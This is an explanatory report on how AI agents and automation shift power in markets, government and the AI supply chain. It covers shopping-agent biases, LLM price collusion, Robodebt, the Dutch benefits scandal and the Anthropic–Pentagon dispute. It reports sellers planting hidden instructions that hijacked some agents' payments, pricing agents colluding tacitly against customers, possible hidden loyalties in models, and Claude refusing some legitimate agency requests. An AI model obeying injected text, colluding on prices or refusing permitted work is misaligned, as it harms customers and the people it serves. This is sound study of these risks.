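When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total utility for customers. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse again with longer lists of results. Going from three search results to a hundred reduced total utility by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could have reached. The argument that agents will spread control depends on their considering sellers whom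 people would never find, which these agents mostly didn't do.

They also tended to accept the first offer that arrived, doing so between 60% and 100% of the time depending on the model and the type of business. They rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, although the smallest advantage, when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, was 4.5 times. A restaurant in such a market would gain more from replying faster than from improving its food. The marketplace's owner would also gain, because it could influence which offer arrived first.

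Some models were easy to trick. Businesses that hid false instructions in their descriptions received all the payments from some GPT-4o agents, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every attempt.

To test what makes an AI agent choose one product over another, Allouah and colleagues showed three models a mock shopping page with eight products and randomly changed the positions, prices, ratings and badges. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. Among staplers, the models never chose some brands. If everyone shopped through Claude Sonnet 4, that watch would take 45% of sales, but if shoppers divided equally among the three models, it would take about 32%. Having several agent suppliers would therefore help keep several products in business, provided the suppliers' models differed.

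The platform's own recommendation had a very large effect. A product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time rose to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model, when it carried an "Overall Pick" badge. Allouah and colleagues also calculated how much more a seller with the badge could charge without losing sales. In their statistical model, the badge adds 1.060 to the product's appeal to Claude Sonnet 4, and the price enters as −1.623 times its logarithm. The two effects cancel when the price rises by a factor of

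e^(1.060 ÷ 1.623) ≈ 1.92

The badge therefore offsets a 92% higher price with Claude Sonnet 4, 65% with GPT-4.1 and 138% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures probably extrapolate beyond the price changes the researchers tested, but they suggest that whoever awards the badge would have considerable power over sellers. A "Sponsored" label slightly reduced a product's chances of being chosen. Platforms might still sell position, since moving to the top row offset about a doubling of price with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1.

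Sellers can adapt to agents too. When an AI system rewrote one product's description, sales clearly rose in a quarter of the tests, by up to 23.6 percentage points. Platforms and sellers could each learn to exploit agents in this way without discussing it. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes Affonso's work on this possibility, called "vertical tacit collusion".

Both teams tested models from 2025, which developers have since replaced, so the exact percentages are out of date. Allouah and colleagues found that newer models made fewer plain mistakes, such as missing the cheapest of several identical products, but that bias didn't fade steadily with each update. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring products in the bottom row to favouring those in the top row, which moved sales between products that had not changed. A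 developer could unintentionally shift income between sellers in this way, and those who lost sales might never learn why.

### Prices without a meeting

AI agents that set prices could lead independent sellers to charge what they would if they had a single owner. Firms have begun to use these agents. Delta Air Lines, for example, has announced that generative AI sets some of its domestic fares.

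Economists compare the results with two benchmarks. At the competitive price, no seller could earn more by changing only its own price. At the monopoly price, the sellers' combined profit is as high as possible. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulated a market with four sellers and a unit cost of 1.00. In that market, each seller's profit per round is 0.08 at the competitive price of 1.33 and 0.20 at the monopoly price of 2.05.

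Sellers can keep prices high without communicating if each understands that undercutting the others would start a price war. If three sellers charge 2.05 and one drops to 1.50, that seller's profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 for one round. If its rivals then cut their prices to the competitive level, its profit falls to 0.08, which is 0.12 less per round than it earned before. After two rounds of the price war, it has lost more than the 0.14 it gained. Economists call this way of keeping prices high tacit collusion. Competition law generally requires an agreement, so it may not apply to these sellers.

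In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that chatbots can keep prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. They put two GPT-4 agents in charge of competing firms for 300 rounds and told them to maximise long-run profit. Prices rose well above the competitive level, and with one version of the instructions, profits came close to the monopoly level. When the instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. The researchers also added a sentence about avoiding price wars to the agents' notes, and prices went up, so concern about price wars was at least part of the cause. A later version of the paper reports that the results hold with GPT-5.2.

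Lee extended the test to four sellers and measured how much of the possible extra profit they captured:

collusion index = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index averaged 79% when all four sellers used Claude Haiku 4.5, 72% with a small Gemini model and 24% with one from DeepSeek. Four copies of GPT-5 nano captured none of the extra profit, but customers didn't benefit, because prices drifted above even the monopoly level and drove buyers away. Lee used each developer's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, so the ranking may not apply to better models.

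The obvious remedy for collusion is to have competitors use different AI systems, but the evidence for it is mixed. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that two identical DeepSeek-R1 agents with long-term goals priced 22% above the competitive level. Giving one of them only short-term goals cut this to 10%, and giving one less information about its rival cut it to 7%. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference. Lee found that mixing models from different developers did not reduce collusion overall, but did when all four sellers used different ones. Sellers that buy from rival AI companies might therefore still collude if their agents have the same goals and data.

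The number of sellers also matters. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. Lee's four sellers colluded much more than Keppo's four, in a different simulated market with different models, so a regulator could not write a safe number of sellers into a rule.

How a firm sets up its AI agent may matter as much as which model it buys. In experiments reported in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), agents that saw the full history of rivals' prices and posted a new price each round could keep prices high. When agents instead received a summary of their own profits and revised their pricing plan every 25 rounds, their prices moved towards the competitive level. A regulator who inspected only the model and its instructions would miss this difference.

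All these markets were much simpler than real ones. Nobody opened a new shop to take advantage of the high prices, and no manager overruled the software. The experiments show that independent agents can behave like a single seller, but not that they usually do.

### Landlords and petrol stations

The American company RealPage sells software that landlords use to set rents. Renters sued RealPage and many of its clients, alleging they conspired to raise rents nationwide. The case resembles the earlier example of sixty shops that use one pricing system, except that a court could have examined who really made the decisions.

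It never did, because the parties settled. The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, describes a fund of $359,925,000 for people who rented homes in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The defendants denied wrongdoing but agreed to change their business practices. Strupp (2026) reported in November, in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, that a federal court had approved the deal.

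Public authorities also brought cases. LivCor, a landlord owned by the investment firm Blackstone, agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. RealPage settled with the federal government and argued that this ended the states' claims too. The states disagree, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Keppo and colleagues note that the federal case focused on landlords sharing information with each other. They found that unequal access to data weakens collusion, which gives some support to that approach.

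Innocent defendants, as well as guilty ones, may prefer paying a settlement to going to trial. A settlement also does not establish how far rents rose or how often landlords followed the software's advice. Statistical studies are better evidence on prices. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) cites an analysis of the US rental market by Calder-Wang and Kim as part of growing evidence that pricing algorithms can raise prices in practice.

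Petrol stations in Germany provide a clearer test because some used pricing software and others did not. According to Lee's summary of a study by Assad and colleagues, profit margins in places with two competing stations rose after both adopted the software, but not when only one did. If the software had only helped each station run better, a single adopter should have gained too. The pattern fits reduced competition, even though the stations used ordinary pricing software and had no shared owner.

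Fish and colleagues also cite Adams and colleagues (2026), who found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. This evidence is weaker than the German comparison because firms that adopt AI early may have been gaining pricing power anyway. Together, the studies show algorithms raising prices in some local markets. Sellers in those markets gain power over their customers but not over one another.

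### Where decisions are made inside a firm

A large firm also has to decide how much its head office should control. In 1945, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against the central planning of whole economies because the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among the people on the spot. His argument also explains why a chain of shops lets its managers place some of their own orders. A manager who knows that a school sports day will empty the drinks fridge on Friday can order more in time, whereas a report to head office would arrive too late.

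Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), reply that AI can make such knowledge usable at the centre. A central system could read the school's calendar, compare it with last year's sales and send the extra drinks on Thursday, and it could do the same kind of work for every shop in the chain at once. The manager's knowledge also gave them bargaining power, because the chain could not easily replace someone who knew the area so well. Once the system has learned the pattern, the chain can replace the manager easily.

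Krier sides with Hayek because much local knowledge is hard to put into words and appears only when people make choices. People may also stop sharing what they know if they realise the system is learning to replace them. AI can therefore collect a lot of local knowledge and still miss what a manager would notice by walking round the shop. How much this matters probably varies by trade, since selling soft drinks produces much better data than calming an angry customer.

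Earlier office technology spread control in some cases and concentrated it in others. In a study of American and European manufacturers, Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2014) distinguished tools that give people information from tools that help them communicate. Plant managers with better information systems made more decisions themselves, while in firms with better internal networks, more decisions went to head office because it was easier to ask the boss.

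AI can spread control or concentrate it. A bank could give each branch's loan officers an assistant that explains the rules and analyses unusual cases, so they need to consult head office less often. Or it could have one model decide every application centrally. Head office usually chooses and configures the software, which is some reason to expect centralisation, but a bank that took every decision away from its branches might lose customers to one that hadn't.

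There is little evidence on whether AI makes firms larger. Large firms use AI more than small ones, but that does not show how AI affects their size. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) found that American firms that invested in AI during the 2010s grew faster, especially if they were already large, and that industries with more AI investment became more concentrated. But a firm that wanted AI in those years had to hire specialists and train systems on its own data. A shop with two employees can now rent a capable model by the month, although a supermarket chain renting the same model still has far more sales records to give it.

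## In government, who gains when software takes over officials' decisions?

A government can leave decisions to its local staff or make them at head office. In 1980 the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that local staff, such as those at a benefits counter, have more say over policy than their rank suggests. He called them street-level bureaucrats, meaning public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over benefits and penalties, so they can often decide how, or whether, to apply a rule. A welfare worker may have to judge whether a claimant could find a job, and no rule settles every such case. Officials also have more work than they have time for, so they develop routines for getting through it. Lipsky argued that these routines become the policy, which takes shape "in the crowded offices and daily encounters of street-level workers".

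Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, found that when two Dutch agencies computerised, much of their officials' discretion passed to the people who designed the software.

### From the counter to the software designer

Dutch officials once awarded student grants largely by personal judgement. They guessed the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided the student could pay for his own education. But officials also knew many of the students and sometimes rang to ask how they were getting on.

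Officials began using computers in the mid-1960s to store records and print letters. Automating one step meant standardising the step before it, so the rules grew more detailed. By the early 1980s officials did little more than accept or reject the computer's proposal. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person looked at a case only if the student objected. By about 2000 students were entering their own data, and the agency was linking its system to the tax authority's income records. Bovens and Zouridis call these stages the street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy.

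Suppose a student applies for a grant at each stage. Her father runs a market stall, and his income has halved since his last tax return.

| | Who can bend the rule for her? | Who can delay her claim? | Who can refuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | The official, by making a new estimate of her father's income | The official, or the superior who must sign | The official or the superior |
| Screen | The official, but only by overriding the computer's proposal | The official, by leaving the form in the tray | The computer proposes a refusal and the official confirms it |
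| System | Nobody, until she objects and a member of staff reads the file | Whoever maintains the system and its data links | The program, following rules that its designers wrote |

A sympathetic official could help this student and ignore the next, but a designer who wants to help can only do so for every student whose family income has fallen, by adding a question to the form. Designers have this influence because laws contain vague terms that they must make exact before a program can apply them. For example, the team behind the student-finance system had to choose how to interpret the rules on travel expenses, and a court later rejected its interpretation.

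Refusing to carry out a policy also becomes harder. A ministry that depends on thousands of officials needs most of them to cooperate, and an official who thinks a rule is cruel can quietly decline to apply it to the person at the counter. Rulers have sometimes had to give way to officials and soldiers who would not obey. When software applies the rule, a designer who refuses to program it can be very inconvenient, but the ministry needs only one willing replacement.

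Speeding fines changed in a similar way. A Dutch police officer who stopped a driver could give a warning instead of a ticket, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. From 1990 a new system sent fines automatically, mostly from camera evidence. It set the amount by speed alone, so a missing sign no longer reduced the fine.

Bovens and Zouridis limit their account to large agencies that handle thousands of similar cases under laws with an "if this, then that" structure. They leave open whether teaching, nursing or ordinary policing would change in the same way. Partial automation can have mixed effects. *Automation and discretion* (De Boer and Raaphorst, 2023), a study of 549 Dutch inspectors, found that automation reduced the discretion they felt they had. It made them more legalistic but also more accommodating.

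### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used a scheme that became known as Robodebt to reclaim welfare payments. A Royal Commission later investigated it, and the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview. The system compared the income that employers had reported to the tax office with the income that people had declared while on benefits. If the figures differed, it told the person to explain the difference online. If the person did not reply, or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the system spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year:

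assumed income per fortnight = annual income ÷ 26

For example, a person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and correctly claim benefits for the other half. The system divided the annual income of A$26,000 evenly across the year, so it counted A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the thirteen in which the person earned nothing. It then treated that income as hidden and demanded money back. The law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight, so the method was unlawful as well as inaccurate.

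Staff had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and asked employers for details before raising a debt. From September 2016 the automated system sent 20,000 notices a week. The department left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online. Pilots had shown that only about 40% of people made contact, so the system would decide many cases by averaging.

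*Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the Royal Commission, estimates that under Robodebt the government raised illegitimate debts of A$1.73 billion against about 433,000 people. The government later cancelled the debts and refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The package of measures that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion.

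Control moved from the compliance officers to senior managers in the Department of Human Services. In February 2015 the social services minister, Scott Morrison, approved further work on the idea after reading a briefing that said it would need new legislation. The proposal that reached Cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging, the scheme's central rule, and falsely said that the way of assessing income would stay the same. Ministers approved it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a general manager had intentionally misled officials in another department while they prepared the proposal, and that in 2017 another senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct, including Morrison.

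Private contractors gained work from Robodebt, but there is little sign that they gained control. Debt collectors pursued people for the money, and the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers helped repair the system and prepared a critical report, which the government never took delivery of.

Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not fit the law. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes an official who raised concerns about the lack of testing in the same year. The Canberra Times reported that front-line workers had tried to raise the alarm but managers had not taken them seriously. These workers had also lost the power to prevent mistakes themselves. An officer who rings an employer before raising a debt can prevent a mistake without anyone's agreement, but once the system raised the debts, the same officer could only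 complain to managers, who were free to ignore the complaint.

Members of an appeals tribunal also rejected debts based on averaging. The department corrected those cases but kept using the method for everyone else, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish the decisions. Two people took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. The Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser on such questions, concluded that averages alone could not prove a debt, and in November the government stopped relying on them. The court confirmed that conclusion in a declaration as part of the settlement of the second case.

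Robodebt matched records and divided one number by another, so it was not AI in today's sense. It is still good evidence that automation can apply a bad rule faster than courts and tribunals can correct it, and that managers can gain control of a policy by removing the staff who checked each case. It is not evidence that a more capable system would make the same mistake. A modern AI agent could probably notice that someone had worked for only half the year, although managers determined to save money could tell it to demand repayment anyway.

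### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, software helped select people for investigation, but officials and judges were responsible for much of the harm. The Dutch state pays parents part of their childcare costs in advance and checks their entitlement later. From 2011, the tax administration used a model that learned from past correct and incorrect applications to pick out suspicious ones, according to the *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) by the Venice Commission, which advises European countries on constitutional law. The model used citizenship as one of its many indicators, and it selected applicants of foreign origin for closer checks.

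The tax administration read the law as "all or nothing", so a parent who could not prove a small part of the costs had to repay the allowance for the whole year. A parent who had received €10,000 but could not show that she had paid the last €200 of her own share could owe the full €10,000. Some families had received about €30,000 a year and had to repay several years' worth. Between 2012 and 2019 the administration also labelled 25,000 to 35,000 people as having acted with malice or gross negligence, which prevented them from repaying in instalments. The label was unjustified in 94% of those cases.

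The tax administration's leaders gained much of the control, but politicians had given them the opportunity. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on Dutch legislation, recommended a clause that would let officials make exceptions in cases of hardship. The government refused. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), a report by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, explains that ministers wanted the benefits office to work like a machine because it had so many payments to make. Parliament then passed the law without a general hardship clause. Political pressure over fraud later made the administration even stricter.

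Parents had few people to turn to. Local social services had no authority over the allowance, and parents could complain only through a telephone call centre. Case managers warned about the policy's effects, but their warnings either never reached senior managers or did not sway them. As early as 2009, the government's legal adviser had recommended assessing cases individually. In 2017 the tax administration's chief legal adviser wrote a memo about serious problems in the system, but parliament did not receive the full text until December 2020. Some parents won in the lower courts, but the Council of State overturned those rulings.

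Lawyers, journalists, the national ombudsman and a few members of parliament kept up the pressure. In October 2019 the Council of State reversed its position and held that the administration must consider whether a demand was proportionate. The government resigned in January 2021. The Council of Europe's *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021) concludes that the country's legal safeguards did eventually work. A family repaying €30,000 had to wait a long time for them to do so.

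The Venice Commission calls the selection model AI, but it was far simpler than today's language models and did not set the amounts that parents owed. The scandal is therefore weak evidence about what happens when AI makes the final decision. It is better evidence that human reviewers are a check on software only if they are allowed to reach a different answer. Officials handled these cases and judges reviewed them, yet neither protected the parents while the administration and the highest court insisted on the strict reading.

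### Announcements and authority since 2025

Governments now have much more capable software, and some have announced ambitious plans for it. A title or a contract can be misleading about who has authority.

In the United States, the most important change so far may be in who can access government data, rather than in how decisions are made. On 20 March 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give designated officials full access to unclassified agency records, and to make it easier for agencies to share and combine them. The order was meant to help find waste and fraud. An official who wants another agency's records normally has to persuade that agency to release them. Removing this step concentrates power even if AI makes no decisions. The order applies only as far as the law permits, so courts can still block a transfer.

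Palantir, an American company whose software combines and searches an organisation's data, is one of the main contractors. In April 2025 the immigration enforcement agency ICE awarded it a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system that helps staff choose whom to deport and track who has left. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, notes that Palantir's chief technology officer said in 2021 that the company aimed to become "the US government's central operating system", and thinks it is steadily moving towards that goal.

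That statement describes an ambition, and the contract does not give Palantir the legal power to deport anyone. The government chooses the priorities and its officers make the arrests. Palantir could still have influence, because its engineers help decide which records the system joins and what staff see first, and because an agency that has organised its work around one system may find it hard to switch. A supplier can also try to restrict how a government uses its product, as the AI company Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon.

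The United Arab Emirates has gone further in its plans for lawmaking. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office that would use AI to connect laws with court rulings and public services, and to suggest amendments. The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said this could make lawmaking up to 70% faster. He later announced that a national AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. The country's rulers still approve the laws, and the Federal National Council, its closest equivalent to a parliament, can only advise on bills. The civil servants who draft the bills are among the few people who can raise problems early, and rulers who rely on AI drafts would need those civil servants less.

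Albania's announcement was the most striking, but it transferred the least authority. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI assistant from the government's online services portal, as a "minister" for public procurement and said it would make public tenders free of corruption. But the president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so its powers legally belonged to him. Diella's practical effect depends on who writes the criteria for each tender, who can overrule a recommendation and whether losing bidders can see the reasons.

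### The case for automated rules

Discretion can be unfair, as when officials at the old Dutch grants office looked out of the window to see whether a student had come by car. A program does not do this. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Groothuis and Svensson, who found that decisions followed the law much more closely when an expert system, a program that applies coded rules, fully supported them. Most errors occurred when the system covered only part of the decision, because officials relied on it too heavily. This is a problem for the common compromise in which software recommends a decision and a person approves it.

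Automated rules can also reduce petty corruption fairly well, but they do little to stop corruption among senior officials. A clerk who can approve or delay a licence can ask for a bribe, and a program that issues the licence to everyone who qualifies removes that opportunity. People still enter the data, write the rules and handle the exceptions, though, and they may take bribes instead. A corrupt designer could do more damage than a clerk who sells one licence at a time, by rigging the criteria for every tender in the country. But auditors can watch twenty designers more closely than 5,000 clerks, provided the system records every change and the auditors don't answer to the person who ordered the change.

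Written rules give outsiders something to inspect. Australia could refund hundreds of thousands of people after a few court cases because the same unlawful method had produced all their debts. If hundreds of officials had each made different mistakes, many of the victims would have needed separate appeals. In the Netherlands, the data protection authority could establish that the model used nationality, though it would have been much harder to prove that individual officials privately suspected people because of it.

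But a record helps only if inspectors also get the information they need to judge it. Australia's Ombudsman concluded in 2017 that Robodebt's rules matched the law, after officials had misled his office about the legal advice. People who received debt notices could not work out how the system had calculated the amounts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, open their rules and algorithms to independent experts, and consult front-line staff when designing new programmes. It also asked the government to consider a body to audit automated decisions. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms so far protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper causes.

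Newer AI is harder to inspect. An expert can read a rule that divides income by 26, but nobody can read a language model's reasons from its parameters in the same way. The Venice Commission suggests keeping anonymised training data so that investigators can look for bias later. An agency could also store every input and output and test what happens when only the applicant's nationality changes. Such tests would show whether the system treats applicants differently by nationality, but not always why.

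Veitch is more pessimistic and argues that law will lose control of autonomous AI, because such systems are not legal persons and do not respond to punishment. But the Australian and Dutch courts ruled against the public agencies rather than the software they used, and the agencies had to change what they did. The same approach could work for an AI agent that decides benefit claims, as long as the agency can still correct or replace it and has enough trained staff to handle the claims in the meantime.

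## Who can command, change or switch off the AI that others depend on?

A benefits agency can correct its own formula, but it can't retrain a language model it rents. It probably buys its AI agents from a software firm. That firm pays a developer for the model, the developer rents computers from a cloud company, and the cloud company probably bought many of its chips from Nvidia. Any of these suppliers could stop serving its customer, but their other powers vary a great deal.

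### From chips to applications

Nvidia has 83% of AI chip sales by value, but both it and its rivals depend on the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. A chip maker can refuse to sell, but it has little control over chips it has already sold, so its power is mostly over who can expand. Governments also use this power. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though Chinese developers have still built the best open-weight models.

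Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out more than half of the world's cloud computing. A cloud company can cut off a customer almost at once, as Microsoft did when it disabled services to an Israeli military unit. AI developers are especially exposed because they rent so much. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it has on hand. But a cloud company that has built data centres for one very large customer also needs that customer to stay in business.

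Only a few developers make the strongest models, while thousands of firms build applications on them. Customers who buy from different firms may therefore still depend on the same developer. A hospital might buy its scheduling, billing and triage software from three firms and find that all three products stop working at once because they run on one developer's model. But an application firm that has tested several models can switch to another developer's model, perhaps without its customers noticing.

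### What a developer can still do after delivery

A developer's control over a model depends largely on where the model runs.

| | Can the developer see how people use it? | Can the developer change it? | Can the developer switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the developer's own service | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| As a fixed copy in a client's system | Not if the client blocks access | Only by offering a new version | No, but it can withhold the next version |
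| As an open-weight model on the user's computers | No | No | No |

A developer can replace the model overnight, add a filter or close an account on its own service. For example, Google's update to Gemini 2.5 Flash could change which products a shopping agent preferred without the shopper doing anything.

The Pentagon used a fixed copy of Claude Gov, a special version of Anthropic's Claude. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the US government, Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts, alter the running model or shut it down. To update the model, Anthropic had to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested before approving it.

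A fixed copy still has whatever restrictions the developer trained into it. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and nobody at the agency seems to have suspected malice. But the agency had to ask Anthropic for help before it could use the model for that work.

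A developer can also keep its strongest model to itself or choose who gets it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced it would deploy its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. It had briefed senior officials before letting anyone outside the company use the model, and it later gave government partners access. An organisation that isn't given access may have to defend its network without a tool that others already have.

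A developer that publishes a model's parameters gives up most of this control. It can't recall the copies, and users can retrain them to remove restrictions or keep the same version for years. Users need computers and engineers to do this, and if they rent the computers, the cloud company can still cut them off. Retraining may also leave some of the original developer's choices in place, possibly including a hidden loyalty to a small group.

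The best open-weight models are only some months behind the best closed ones, which limits the damage a developer can do by withdrawing its model. A customer with a tested open-weight replacement loses only those months of progress. That loss might hardly affect an insurer sorting claims, but it might quickly become a problem for a bank defending itself against hackers who have the newest models. Customers also have this protection only as long as somebody keeps publishing good open-weight models.

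### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI could choose a target and launch a strike by itself. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

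In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with surveillance. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told the company that the Pentagon had other suppliers, and that they would never hold a veto over the Pentagon.

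On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats conflicted, because compelling Anthropic to supply Claude implied that the government needed a product it was also threatening to treat as too dangerous to use.

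Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. The formal supply chain risk designation followed on 3 March, the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The next day, the official who had written the four-page case against Anthropic emailed Amodei about their draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

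Hegseth's ban on contractors could have hurt Anthropic more than losing Pentagon sales. Amazon and Google supply computing to Anthropic and also sell cloud services to the military, so the order, taken literally, would have forced them to choose between the two. The government's lawyers later described the designation much more narrowly. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for other work, and even to write software for a national security system under a general licence.

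### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The law before her concerned the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. The government now conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, and Lin found no reasonable basis for thinking that Anthropic would sabotage it. She concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them, and had denied it a fair hearing. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier.

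On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind it covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its use. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. An argument over Claude's use in a military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. According to the Northern District of California order, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

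The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that its motives did not matter. In response to evidence that Anthropic could not interfere with a running copy, it reasoned that the Pentagon needs new versions and that Anthropic shapes each one through training. The judges wrote that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

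A developer's control over the next version of a model seems to deserve more attention than a hidden off switch. A ministry can use the same tank for thirty years, but it may fall far behind an opponent if it keeps the same AI model for two. The faster models improve, the more control over the next version resembles control over the current one.

Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" appears beside words such as "sabotage" and should therefore mean something deliberately subversive, which an openly stated contract term is not. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Joel Thayer, whose America First Policy Institute supported the Pentagon, objects instead to the uncertainty that commanders face when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses (*AFPI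 Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, 2026).

The two rulings are compatible because they interpret different laws, and the appeals judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the law in her case. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for that forecast. The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

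### Who prevailed?

So far, neither side has been able to make the other do what it wanted. The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic as a supplier, but Anthropic kept its two restrictions, so the Pentagon did not get Claude on its own terms. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports.

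Anthropic's bargaining position depended on how easily the government could replace it. In February a rival was ready to sign, and in March the government called Anthropic a threat. By April, Anthropic had Mythos, which offered something that others lacked, and the government was interested again. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos. Senior White House officials were also discussing collaboration with Amodei.

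The US government had stronger powers than those it used. It never invoked the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether it could force a developer to supply a model without restrictions. It also had an advantage because Anthropic and its main American rivals are based in the United States. A government without a leading developer of its own could ban Claude but would find it much harder to compel Anthropic to supply it.

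A restriction like Anthropic's spreads power by requiring one more party to agree before the military can use a capable AI system for mass surveillance. That requirement would disappear if the Pentagon won the dispute. But nobody elected the people who hold this veto, as Hegseth pointed out, and they could use it for worse purposes than limiting surveillance. The value of the veto therefore depends largely on who controls the developer.

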